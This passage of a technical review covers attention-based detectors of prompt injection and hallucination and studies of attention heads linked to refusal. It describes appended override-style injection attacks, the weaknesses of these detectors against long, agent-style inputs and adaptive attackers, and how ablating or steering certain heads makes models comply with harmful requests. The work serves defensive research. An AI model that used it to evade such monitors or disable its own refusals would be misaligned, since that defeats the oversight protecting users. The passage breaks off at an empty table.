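These methods explain scores before the softmax, which only partly explain an attention weight. Adding 3 to every token's score leaves all the weights unchanged, so a feature pair can contribute a lot to one token's score without affecting where the head attends, if it adds the same amount to every other token's score. A full explanation has to compare a token's score with the other tokens' scores. It also has to show that the resulting attention affected the output, which requires interventions.

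### When a score can replace an intervention

Attribution scores need the least accuracy when they are used only to choose which interventions to run. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of deceptive reasoning, ranks heads by attribution patching and then replaces their activations with those from an honest continuation of the same text. Errors in the ranking make the search less efficient, but the evidence for the causal claim comes from the patches.

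Someone who wants to rely on the scores themselves should first calibrate them against interventions. Sometimes a few interventions are enough. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) measured a few real interventions on a small model and fitted a single multiplier to all the gradient estimates, which corrected most of the error from saturation. The paper recommends checking the corrected estimates on interventions not used in the fit, and moving to more detailed measurements if the error is still too large. But a single multiplier can't change the order of the components, so it wouldn't help with a model like π0.5, for which the ranking itself was wrong.

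Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, correct each component's estimate separately. They noticed that attribution patching tends to misjudge a given attention head in the same direction on every prompt of a task. They therefore patched the heads on some calibration prompts, averaged each head's error, and added that average to its estimates on new prompts. On factual recall, this cut the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79% without any further patching. The curvature correction helped least on factual recall, so measuring the errors seems to work better there than deriving them. The method makes up for the compute used in calibration within a few thousand prompts.

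Correcting estimates on a single prompt, with no earlier data, is harder. In this case, Zhang and colleagues patched a small sample of components and shifted all the other estimates by the sample's median error, which reduced the error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B. They warn that corrections learned from unrepresentative measurements can make the estimates worse.

An attribution score that takes little compute can replace an intervention once it has been checked against that intervention on the same model and the same kind of input. The check should include low-scoring components, because patching only the highest-scoring ones, as researchers naturally do, can reveal false positives but not important heads that the score missed.

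A developer who claims that no other head matters could still be missing many, even if a random sample turns up none. If the developer patches 100 randomly chosen heads with low scores and finds no large effects, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such heads have one. Among the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.3-70B, that could still be about 150. If the calibration used ordinary emails, it would also have to be repeated on emails that contain attacks, because an attack may work by pushing a head out of the range in which its gradient was informative.

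## Detectors that read attention to flag attacks and errors

Unlike an attribution score, a detector only has to separate attacks from harmless inputs. Attention Tracker does this almost perfectly on short prompts with blunt attacks, but it has often done little better than guessing on the long, structured material that agents read.

### How Attention Tracker works

The method uses attention weights from a single position, the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to begin its response. It has four steps:

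1. For each head, add up the attention that the last token gives to the user's instruction, $A(I)$, and to the outside material, $A(D)$. The head's focus score is the instruction's share of the two:
$$\text{focus} = \frac{A(I)}{A(I) + A(D)}$$
2. Choose the heads, once for each model. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, and paired each with an instruction to say a certain word. They made attacks by appending an order to ignore that instruction and say something else. A head qualifies if its average focus score μ falls under attack by a wide margin relative to the standard deviations σ:
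$$\mu_{\text{harmless}} - 4\sigma_{\text{harmless}} > \mu_{\text{attack}} + 4\sigma_{\text{attack}}$$
3. For each new prompt, average the focus scores of the chosen heads.
4. Flag the prompt if the average is below a threshold.

The original paper describes using $A(I)$ alone, but Kawasaki and Lee point out that its public code uses the ratio. The difference matters because attention sinks make the ratio sensitive to small changes in the weights. If a head gives 0.90 of its attention to the first token, 0.07 to the instruction and 0.03 to an email, its focus score is 0.70. If an attack then moves 0.05 from the instruction to the email, the score drops to 0.20.

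Under the selection rule, a head that averages 0.80 on harmless sentences and 0.40 on attacks, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04, passes because four standard deviations below the harmless average (0.68) is still higher than four above the attack average (0.56). Only about 0.3% of heads in Llama-3-8B pass, or roughly three out of 1,024. Hung and colleagues tested these heads on deepset, a public collection of short prompts, and got an AUROC (the chance of ranking a random attack above a random harmless input) of 0.986. Averaging over every head gave 0.821, and a slightly stricter rule, with five standard deviations instead of four, gave 0.869, so detection depends heavily on which heads are chosen.

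Across five models, Attention Tracker scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on deepset and a second set of short prompts. Hung and colleagues call the method training-free because it needs no examples of real attacks. But it still needs the 30 sentences to choose attention heads, and it relies on those heads behaving the same way on all other inputs.

### Short prompts and agent tasks

Kawasaki and Lee tested that assumption in October 2026 on the same five models, which have 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They first fixed a bug in the public code, which could insert a second start-of-text token and overcounted the instruction's length by one. The code could therefore sum attention over slightly the wrong tokens, which is a sizeable error when the instruction is only a few words long.

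They used four datasets. Deepset contains short, self-contained prompts. LLMail-Inject contains emails from a competition to attack a simulated assistant. InjecAgent and AgentDojo contain instructions hidden in the results an agent gets from its tools. In AgentDojo, these appear in the middle of multi-step tasks, such as handling a bank account.

Kawasaki and Lee also built their own detector, AttnDA. It starts from the same focus scores but gives every head *h* its own weight:

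$$w_h = \frac{\mu_{h,\,\text{attack}} - \mu_{h,\,\text{harmless}}}{\sigma^2_{h,\,\text{attack}} + \sigma^2_{h,\,\text{harmless}}}$$

A head counts for more if its focus score changes a lot under attack and varies little otherwise. (The full formula adds a small constant for stability.) A head whose focus score rises under attack gets a positive weight, whereas Attention Tracker discards such heads.

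The table gives the average AUROC over the five models. "Simple sentences" means the method learned from GPT-4's sentences, and "same dataset" means it learned from other examples in the dataset being tested.

| Dataset | Attention Tracker, simple sentences | Attention Tracker, same dataset | AttnDA, simple sentences | AttnDA, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
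| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Choosing Attention Tracker's heads on similar material was enough to make it work on InjecAgent but barely helped on AgentDojo. This suggests that the problem on AgentDojo is the detector's rule, which assumes that heads attend less to the instruction during an attack. Kawasaki and Lee examined individual heads in one model, Qwen2-1.5B. Nearly all the useful heads fit this assumption on deepset and LLMail-Inject, but on AgentDojo 41.7% of heads attended more to the instruction during an attack. These heads made up 27.1% of AttnDA's total squared weight, so they provided a substantial part of its signal.

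The AgentDojo results rest on only 51 samples, because the researchers ran out of GPU memory for the rest of the benchmark. When they refitted the weights on resampled data, the sign flipped for 25.6% of the heads in at least a quarter of the refits, so the weights are weak evidence about how any particular head behaves. The gap between 0.62 and 0.94 is large enough to take seriously, since the 95% interval for AttnDA's score runs from 0.84 to 1.00. However, that interval covers only uncertainty from the choice of test samples, not from the small training set.

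The other datasets have weaknesses too. InjecAgent has 992 attacks but only 16 harmless samples. LLMail-Inject came with no harmless emails, so Kawasaki and Lee made some by having GPT-4o-mini delete the planted text from each attack. This left the harmless emails shorter, which could make them easier to tell apart from attacks than they would be in a real inbox.

#### What AttnDA learned

AttnDA's success on AgentDojo depended on training on AgentDojo data. Versions trained on the other datasets scored only 0.62 to 0.65 there. The weights AttnDA learned on AgentDojo were almost unrelated to those it learned elsewhere, with cosines between 0.06 and 0.17, while two sets learned from resamples of AgentDojo had an average cosine of 0.80. We would expect a much higher similarity across datasets if agent tasks only added noise to the usual signal, so they seem to involve different attention heads.

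More flexible versions overfitted badly. One accounted for how heads in the same layer vary together. After training on AgentDojo with Qwen2-1.5B, it scored 0.983 on new AgentDojo samples but 0.262 on InjecAgent, where it ranked most attacks as less suspicious than harmless material. The standard AttnDA, which ignores relationships between heads, scored 0.883 on AgentDojo and 0.836 on InjecAgent.

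Attention still transferred better to new datasets than the last layer's activations did. When Kawasaki and Lee trained a classifier on those activations, its average AUROC on datasets it hadn't learned from was 0.58, compared with 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.79 for AttnDA. A focus score discards nearly all the detail about a particular text, such as its keywords. Kawasaki and Lee suspect that activations contain more of this detail and so give a classifier more ways to overfit.

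### Whether an attack is present and whether it works

All these tests count an input as an attack if it contains a planted instruction, whether or not the model obeys it. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) separated the attacks that succeeded from those that failed. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open-weight models from 2026, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and used GPT-5.6 to judge whether each response did what the attacker wanted. Qwen obeyed 800 of the attacks and Gemma 569. They then measured how well five detectors distinguished the successful attacks, and separately the failed ones, from the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

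| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The last four detectors use activations instead of attention. The exposure probe is a classifier trained to recognise when an agent has just read an injection. The role-confusion score, adapted from Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, measures how closely the model's internal representation of the planted text resembles that of a system message. J-lens estimates which words the model is inclined to produce, and here the researchers used it to look for concepts such as "injection" and "fraud". PIShield is a classifier trained to separate prompts with injections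 from clean ones.

Attention Tracker was the best detector of successful attacks on both models and among the worst at detecting failed ones. PIShield did much better on failed attacks. Gupta and Tembey's explanation is that a blatant injection is easy for a model to recognise and so to resist, while a subtler one may go unrecognised and still shape the response. A model has to use information from a planted instruction to follow it, and Attention Tracker measures something close to that use.

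This is plausible, but the successful and failed attacks also differed in wording. To get more successes, the researchers replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that end by telling the model to treat the planted text as the controlling request. That ending resembles the crude command Hung and colleagues used to choose heads, so we'd expect Attention Tracker to catch it. The stronger versions account for 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. The gap between successful and failed attacks is about the same in both models, at 0.25 and 0.26, so the added ending probably isn't the main reason for it, though other differences in wording, length or type of attack could be.

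Attention Tracker's overall AUROC, 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma, is the average of its AUROCs for successful and failed attacks, weighted by the number of each. If a model got better at resisting injections, the overall score would tend to fall even if Attention Tracker still detected successful attacks just as well.

#### Separate probes for presence and success

Which of the two a developer wants to detect depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system blocks every email that contains an injection, users lose the summaries of emails that the model would have handled correctly. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, built a detector that tries to avoid this. It computes the same ratio as Attention Tracker in every head, and uses the ratios in two classifiers:

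1. The presence probe learns to separate clean inputs from inputs with an injection.
2. The success probe learns only from attacks, and separates those the model obeyed from those it resisted. Getting these labels requires running the model on each training attack and checking its response.
3. When the system is in use, it blocks an input only if both probes give a score above their thresholds. Neither needs the model to write anything first.

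Across six models and four tasks, the presence probe and Attention Tracker both had an AUROC of 1.000. But the presence probe's score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the success probe.

The two probes also relied on different heads. In Qwen3-8B, the presence probe used about 10 heads for each task, mostly ones that shifted attention towards the outside material. The success probe typically used 100 to 300 heads, and in roughly half of them, successful attacks were associated with relatively more attention to the original instruction. So a model can attend more to its instruction in many heads and still fail to follow it.

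BASIS had a large practical benefit in some settings. When judging the sentiment of a text, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks even with the most basic of six prompt templates. Attention Tracker would have blocked all 322. BASIS blocked 12.4% of them and let through successful attacks amounting to 1.6% of the 500. BASIS did much worse on translation with the larger Qwen3-32B, blocking 22% to 38% of the attacks that the model would have resisted, depending on the template. In that setting, 6% to 19% of all attacks got through and succeeded, which few developers would accept to avoid some unnecessary refusals.

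Training on attack success seems to matter more than having two probes. A single probe trained this way on both clean inputs and attacks predicted success almost as well as the two probes (0.949). It also blocked almost the same share of resisted attacks, 18.7% compared with 18.4% for the two probes.

### Reconciling the results

Attention Tracker's AUROC was 1.000 in the tests by Qin and colleagues, 0.949 on successful attacks against Qwen, and 0.57 on AgentDojo. At least four differences between the studies could explain why these scores vary.

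The tests differ in the format of the attack. Qin and colleagues used fixed templates that append an order to the end of the text and demand that the whole response be an exact phrase, such as "haha pwned!". Hung and colleagues used almost the same attack to select heads, and the order comes right before, or close to, the position where the detector reads attention. Gupta and Tembey's attacks are inside support tickets, log files and conversations, although each prompt clearly labels the task and the external content. AgentDojo's attacks are inside structured tool results that don't have such a simple layout.

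Length affects the focus score because the score compares total attention. Suppose a head gives each token of an instruction 20 times as much attention as each token of the outside material. With a 20-token instruction and a 100-token email, the focus score is 400/500, or 0.80. With a 2,000-token tool result, it's 400/2,400, or 0.17, even if the result is harmless. A threshold that works for emails would flag every long tool result. If tool results vary in length, the resulting variation in the score can easily exceed the effect of an attack. Hung and colleagues found that length made little difference to the focus score, but AgentDojo's inputs are far longer than deepset's. In Kawasaki and Lee's plot for Llama-3-8B, the scores of attacks and harmless inputs largely overlapped.

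The models differ as well. Attention Tracker averaged 0.57 on AgentDojo, but it scored 0.39 with Qwen2-1.5B and 0.83 with Gemma-2-9B. Gupta and Tembey used newer and larger models.

The last difference is in the labels. Kawasaki and Lee counted every injection, including any that the models would have ignored. If the models ignored most of them, the fair comparison is with the 0.64 to 0.69 that Gupta and Tembey found for failed attacks, and 0.57 is less surprising. Someone could check this fairly easily by splitting AgentDojo's attacks by outcome and testing the models Gupta and Tembey used. Until then, I would put more weight on format and length, because Attention Tracker did poorly on AgentDojo even after learning from it.

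### Detecting hallucinations

Researchers have also used attention to detect hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that the source material doesn't support. Lookback Lens (2024) compared how much each head attended to the prompt with how much it attended to the response so far. A model that has stopped using its source is presumably more likely to hallucinate.

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, use attention sinks instead. Their detector, SinkProbe, gives each token a sink score, which is the average attention it receives from the tokens after it:

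$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i}\sum_{u=i}^{T}\alpha_{ui}$$

Here *T* is the length of the text and $\alpha_{ui}$ is the attention weight from token *u* to token *i*. SinkProbe passes the few highest scores in each head to a simple classifier trained on answers labelled as correct or hallucinated.

It beat six other attention-based detectors, including Lookback Lens, on 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, mostly by around 1%. Its AUROC ranged from about 0.76 to 0.90, which is useful for deciding which answers to check but too low to rely on alone. The classifier was trained and tested on the same dataset each time, so we don't know how well it would do on unfamiliar questions.

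Binkowski and colleagues suggest that hallucinations come from a breakdown in how information flows through the model. They found that the classifier tended to rely on layers where the size of the heads' outputs differed most between hallucinated and correct answers. This would make sense if the relevant sinks, unlike most, had long value vectors and so affected the output. But they say that the signal is a correlation and that nobody has yet intervened on it. The strongest sinks were mostly special tokens, spaces, punctuation and markers of answer format, so the classifier may have partly learned how a model formats wrong answers.

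### Useful without being a cause

Results from Qin and colleagues show that attention can reveal an attack even when the model doesn't follow it. With their two strongest prompt templates, Qwen3-8B resisted all 500 attacks on the sentiment task, and Attention Tracker flagged all 500. The shift in attention was therefore not enough to hijack the model, contrary to the simplest version of Hung and colleagues' explanation. Some heads probably respond to any text that looks like a command, and the detector works whether or not later layers act on what those heads copy.

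Such a detector has the drawback of depending on familiar inputs. Commands are linked to attacks in film reviews, where harmless text rarely contains them, but the link is much weaker in an office inbox, where colleagues routinely ask each other to do things.

A detector can also learn something that only accompanies attacks in the test data. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examined classifiers trained on a model's activations to monitor agents over many turns. Such classifiers had reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98. But simple statistics about the conversation, which didn't include the content of the injection, scored 0.91 to 0.98 in the standard evaluation. They did so mostly from position, because the attacks came at different points in the conversation from the harmless examples, and after different amounts of text.

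Differences in the length of tool results could also have helped AttnDA on AgentDojo. Focus scores depend on length, so a classifier that combines hundreds of them could learn to recognise long tool results instead of attacks. Kawasaki and Lee's results don't rule this out. A good control would compare each attack with a harmless tool result of the same length at the same point in the same task.

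Attackers can also break the correlation on purpose. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that Attention Tracker misses far more attacks when attackers adapt to it.

### When attacks are rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless documents, and that one document in 1,000 contains an attack. In a million documents:

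- There are 1,000 attacks, and the detector catches 800 of them.
- There are 999,000 harmless documents, and it flags 49,950 of them.
- Of the 50,750 alarms, 800 are real, which is about 1.6%.

More generally, if *p* is the share of documents that contain attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\text{detection rate}\times p}{\text{detection rate}\times p + \text{false-alarm rate}\times(1-p)}$$

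AUROC doesn't depend on *p*, so it can't reveal this problem. The detector in the example is strong. If its scores for attacks and for harmless documents follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.96, slightly higher than Attention Tracker's best result on successful attacks in Gupta and Tembey's study.

Under the same assumption, a threshold strict enough to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would also cut the detection rate from 80% to about 27%. Roughly a fifth of the alarms would then be real, but nearly three-quarters of the attacks would go undetected. Published results should therefore include the detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* also warns against judging detectors by AUROC alone.

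A detector can also have a low average false-alarm rate and still flag nearly every harmless document of a particular kind. In its tests of an attention tracker and other detectors, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) therefore reports the highest false-alarm rate on any single piece of harmless content. This is sensible, since a company that receives thousands of similar invoices a day can't use a detector that flags invoices.

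How much harm a false alarm does depends on what it triggers. With only 1.6% of its alarms correct, the detector couldn't be allowed to block documents by itself, but it could still be well worth using to select documents for a second check. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* describes two-layer systems in which a fast filter passes suspicious items to a slower detector based on a language model. The slower check takes about a second per item, so checking all million documents would take about 278 hours of computing, while checking only the 50,750 flagged ones would take about 14. The whole system can't catch more attacks than the filter does, though, because the 200 attacks that the filter missed never reach the second check.

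### The cost of reading attention

Attention weights are in principle available during an ordinary run, but software for running language models usually doesn't keep them. Optimized attention code saves a great deal of memory by computing each head's output without storing the full table of weights. Gupta and Tembey had to switch to a slower standard implementation to get the weights for Attention Tracker, but the other four detectors didn't require this change.

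The attention table has an entry for every pair of tokens in every head. Qwen2-1.5B has 336 heads, so a prompt of 2,048 tokens produces about 1.4 billion entries. Kawasaki and Lee measured peak memory rising from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes at this length, while their activation-based classifier needed only 2.2. The number of entries grows with the square of the prompt length, so a 20,000-token prompt, which is ordinary for an agent, would need several hundred extra gigabytes.

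Most of this overhead is avoidable. Attention Tracker, AttnDA and BASIS use only the last token's attention, which for Qwen2-1.5B and 2,048 tokens is fewer than 700,000 numbers. Kawasaki and Lee suggest computing only that row of each attention matrix but haven't done it. SinkProbe is harder to run efficiently because it needs the attention that each token receives from all later ones, which Binkowski and colleagues say would take specialised code.

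These detectors also require access to the model's internals. A company that uses a closed model through its developer's interface can't run them unless the developer shares something like a focus score.

Newer models have fewer attention weights to read. Qwen3.6 uses full attention only in every fourth layer (10 of 40). Experiments by Afendulev and colleagues on similar hybrid models suggest that the other layers can carry much of an instruction's influence on behaviour. An attention-based detector would miss an attack that took effect only through those layers. This hasn't been an obvious problem so far, since Attention Tracker found 19 suitable heads in Qwen3.6 and did better there than on Gemma. But the attacks in that test were fairly explicit, and planted text that changes a model's tone or persona without a clear command might leave less of a trace in the ten layers the detector can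 read.

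## Attention heads said to carry refusal

The claim that particular attention heads carry a model's refusals is stronger than the claim that those heads are useful to a detector, because a detector can use a head that has no causal effect. Several researchers who make the stronger claim have tested it by removing heads and measuring the share of harmful requests the model then answers. In the best-known test, disabling a single head raised that share from 0.04 to 0.64. The result depended heavily on how the researchers disabled the head, and later studies that chose heads by other rules have found refusal heads in other parts of the model.

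### How Ships and Sahara choose heads

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, ran that test on Llama-2-7b-chat, an early chat model from Meta with 1,024 heads. They estimated that generating full responses after every removal would have taken about 850 hours on one GPU. Their quicker method for finding promising heads took about six hours.

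Their score, called Ships, uses only the model's probabilities for the next token after a harmful request *q*. They compute these probabilities with head *h* intact (*p*) and with it disabled ($p_{-h}$), and measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{Ships}(q,h)=\sum_v p(v\mid q)\,\ln\frac{p(v\mid q)}{p_{-h}(v\mid q)}$$

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. The score is zero if disabling the head doesn't change the probabilities, and it grows the more they change.

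A high score doesn't show that the model has become less safe. Suppose the first word of a model's response is "I" (as in "I cannot help") with probability 0.90, "Sorry" with probability 0.05 and "Sure" with probability 0.05. Disabling one head moves 0.30 of the probability from "I" to "Sure", and disabling another moves 0.30 from "I" to "Sorry". Both heads score 0.27, although only disabling the first makes the model more likely to comply.

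Zhou and colleagues argue that this rarely matters, because refusals are so uniform that any departure from them suggests a shift towards compliance. They had to generate full responses to check that assumption. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes Ships as the fall in the probability of a refusal, with any rise counted as zero. That score would suit the purpose better, but Zhou and colleagues defined Ships differently.

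Zhou and colleagues used a second version of Ships to find heads that matter across many requests. They collected the model's final activations for a set of harmful requests and used singular value decomposition to extract the main patterns of variation among them. They then disabled a head, extracted the patterns again, and added up the angles between the old and new patterns. This version can't distinguish a shift towards compliance from any other change either.

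Sahara uses the second version to search for a group of heads. It first picks the head with the highest score. With that head disabled, it tries each remaining head, adds the one that gives the group the highest score, and repeats this step to add more. Choosing three heads from 1,024 takes 1,024 + 1,023 + 1,022 = 3,069 trials. The search can find a backup head that matters only once the first head is disabled, but it can miss a pair of heads if neither has much effect alone. Groups of about three had the most effect on compliance. When Zhou and colleagues removed more, the models began to write nonsense, which the test counted as a failure to comply.

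### Flattened attention and shrunken output

Zhou and colleagues disabled heads in two ways. Flattening a head's attention gives each of the *i* tokens it can attend to the same weight, 1/*i*, so the head copies an average of them all. Shrinking a head's output almost to zero leaves its attention weights unchanged and is much like zero ablation.

The rise from 0.04 to 0.64 came from flattening whichever head scored highest on Ships for each request. In Vicuna-7b, a chat model built on the same base model as Llama-2-7b-chat, compliance rose from 0.27 to 0.55. The table shows how much compliance rose in Llama-2-7b-chat on two sets of harmful requests, both when the researchers chose heads for each request and when they chose them for the whole set.

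| Heads chosen for | Test set | One flattened | One shrunk | Three flattened | Three shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each request | Malicious Instruct | +0.66 | +0.07 | +0.33 | +0.32 |
| Each request | JailbreakBench | +0.62 | +0.03 | +0.39 | +0.41 |
| Whole set | Malicious Instruct | +0.63 | +0.01 | +0.72 | +0.02 |
| Whole set | JailbreakBench | +0.58 | −0.01 | +0.68 | −0.01 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that refusal relies on these heads to extract information about harm, which a flat average misses. But a head whose output has shrunk to nothing doesn't supply that information either, so if losing the information were the whole explanation, shrinking the output should do as much damage as flattening the attention. They suggest that other parts of the model compensate when the output is shrunk. Self-repair is common enough to make this plausible, but it doesn't explain why those parts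 don't also compensate when the attention is flat.

One likely reason is that a flattened head still writes to the residual stream, and may write much more than usual. In the earlier example, a head gives 0.90 of its attention to a sink with a very short value vector, so its output has a length of only 0.085. With equal weights on all three tokens, the length would be 0.98, nearly twelve times as much. Later layers would receive a strong signal that this head does not normally send. They might respond as they do to a harmless request, or the signal might disrupt them. In either case, the flattened head could interfere with refusal even if refusal does not normally depend on that head.

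A better test would replace the head's output with its output on a harmless request of similar length. This would remove the information about harm while keeping the output at a realistic size. If the model then complied with the harmful request, the case for Zhou and colleagues' reading would be much stronger.

The difference between the two methods is also less consistent than the headline result suggests. With three heads chosen for each request, shrinking raised compliance about as much as flattening did. In Vicuna, with heads chosen for the whole of Malicious Instruct, shrinking had a slightly larger average effect (0.13 against 0.11). The results for the two methods probably also come from different heads, since each method ranked the heads separately and the two top tens for Llama-2-7b-chat barely overlapped.

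Zhou and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that refusal is stored in attention heads. When they replaced all the chat model's attention parameters with those from its base model, which hadn't been through safety training, the hybrid stayed almost as safe as the original. So most of what safety training added must be in other parts of the model. The heads may pick out features of a request that the base model could already recognise, and refusal may depend on what later components do with those features.

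### What the test counted and compared

Zhou and colleagues measured compliance crudely, counting a response as harmful if it contained none of about forty words and phrases. The list included "I cannot" and "illegal" but also "However" and "In fact". They lengthened it after reading the altered models' responses, and they excluded very short or repetitive responses. A vague, unhelpful answer could still count as compliance, which would raise the measured rate of harmful responses, while a harmful answer containing "However" would count as a refusal and lower it. These errors seem unlikely to explain a jump of 0.60, but they make smaller differences hard to interpret.

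The controls for single heads were good. Zhou and colleagues disabled all 1,024 heads one at a time, which is more informative than testing a few at random. Most had a negligible effect, and the same heads mattered on both sets of requests. For groups, they report no comparison with random groups of the same size, though disabling three or five heads together can do more general damage than disabling any one of them. Huang also stresses that ablating a head isn't enough by itself to establish that it has a specific causal role.

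They checked for general damage with five standard tests of reading and reasoning, and Llama-2-7b-chat's scores fell only a little. Flattening usually lowered scores less than two established pruning methods did, while shrinking lowered them about as much. So the altered model still worked, though these tests require only short answers and wouldn't reveal much about its longer writing.

### Heads chosen by other rules

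#### Heads from which a probe can read harm

In *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied models that accept images as well as text. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, on each head's output to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. When trained on 10% of the data, the probes exceeded 80% accuracy for more than half the heads. When trained on a couple of examples, they did so for only a few heads, which the researchers called safety heads.

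This rule selects heads from which harm is easy to decode, whether or not the model uses them. To test their role, the researchers zeroed 32 of them. Refusals of malicious prompts fell by 15%, while performance on a general test of image understanding barely changed. However, the paper is inconsistent about the effect of zeroing more or fewer heads, and in one passage it says that refusals rise steadily as more safety heads are zeroed.

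Zeroing 32 random heads did far more general damage, and the model began to give irrelevant answers. The random heads are therefore a poor control, because the refusal rate of a broken model means little. Random heads from the same layers, or groups whose zeroing does equal damage to general ability, would have been fairer controls.

#### Heads that suppress refusal

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that work against refusal in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They trained a probe to predict refusal from the model's internal state and applied it at every token. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high until the last few tokens, which mark the end of the thinking, and then fell sharply.

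The probe may not measure an intention to refuse, because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its other examples came from ordinary chat. It could have learned to recognise harmful topics instead. The collapse is harder to dismiss, because it occurred on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones that end with the same tokens, and better-aligned models showed little or none of it.

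The team passed each head's output through the probe separately and found a small set of heads, mostly in deeper layers, that pushed the prediction towards compliance. Removing 10% of heads more than doubled the probe's refusal score, but this is weak evidence because the team had chosen the heads for lowering that score. The rate of harmful responses is a more independent test. It fell below 10% when the team removed 3% of heads, and two of the models had started at 31% to 32% on one benchmark. But the main results include no comparison with removing random heads, and removing heads could also reduce harmful responses by making the model generally less capable of answering.

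#### Heads that attacks suppress

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) examines which heads change when a jailbreak succeeds, rather than which heads matter when a model refuses. It measures how much each head contributes to the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. It then compares these contributions across harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and the same harmful requests inside a successful jailbreak.

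To decide whether a head had changed, they used the overlap between its distributions of contributions, $p_1$ and $p_2$, on two kinds of input:

$$\text{overlap}=\int \min\bigl(p_1(x),\,p_2(x)\bigr)\,dx$$

Overlap ranges from 0, when the distributions share nothing, to 1, when they are identical. A head qualified if the overlap was below 0.5 both between harmful and harmless requests and between harmful requests with and without the attack. In Llama-3-8B, 21 of the 416 heads examined contributed less under attack, mostly in the earliest layers, and 17 contributed more, mostly in the middle layers. Another 80 responded differently to harmful and harmless requests but changed little under attack.

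These counts depend heavily on the threshold. A threshold of 0.4 gives 7 suppressed heads and 8 strengthened ones, while 0.6 gives 45 and 51. The sample was also small, because only 176 of about 10,000 attacks on Llama-3 succeeded on requests that the model otherwise refused.

To test whether suppressing the first group matters, the researchers pushed those heads' outputs away from refusal on harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. Compliance rose from 0% to 99.5% in Llama-3-8B and to 83.7% in Llama-2. Intervening on the same number of random heads gave average compliance of 4.0% and 10.2% over ten draws. The effect is strong and the control is useful, but the random heads weren't matched by layer, and a change in the earliest layers can affect every later layer.

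The paper claims only that this is a sufficient route to compliance, since real attacks may also use others. Its experiments also pushed the heads in a chosen direction, which is a stronger change than removing them. A more direct test would restore these heads, during successful jailbreaks, to their outputs on the plain request. If refusal returned, suppressing these heads would be part of how the attacks worked.

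The second group, which the researchers call safety-aligned heads, is meant to explain why a model's internal harm signal persists during a jailbreak. Suppressing these heads during attacks weakened the signal in later layers by 14% in Llama-3 and 18% in Llama-2, so most of it came from elsewhere. These heads also seem unlikely to respond mainly to harm. The words of the harmful request affected both groups about equally, while the words of the attack strongly lowered the first group's contributions and raised the second's. The second group may partly be responding to text that looks like an attack. The 80 stable heads seem to fit the idea of heads that keep registering harm better.

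#### Heads aligned with the refusal direction

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, scored each head by the length of its output along the refusal direction. They ignored the sign, so a head that strongly opposed refusal could rank as highly as one that supported it. Removing the top 50 heads led Llama-3 to answer harmful requests in detail.

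Huang and colleagues' results for Qwen show how a safety measure can count confused replies as cautious ones. As they removed more heads, Qwen more often replied that it was sorry but wasn't sure what the user meant. Such replies made up 4% of responses after 100 heads were removed and 46% after 200. A measure based on a list of refusal phrases would count these replies as refusals, although the model had only become less coherent. Huang and colleagues used a separate language model, Llama Guard, to judge harm, but even a good judge would rate a confused reply as harmless.

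Most of their heads were in the middle and later layers, while Sahara's were mainly in early ones. This difference is expected, because projection onto the refusal direction measures only a head's direct effect, which tends to understate the importance of early layers, whereas Ships measures the total effect.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) gives another reason not to expect a single list of refusal heads by distinguishing refusals for safety from refusals for lack of knowledge. In most cases, removing heads aligned with the knowledge direction weakened the knowledge signal more than removing random heads did. MLPs in late layers also contributed, so a study of heads alone would miss part of the mechanism.

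#### Why the results conflict

| Study | Models | How it chose heads | Comparison heads | Evidence on side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
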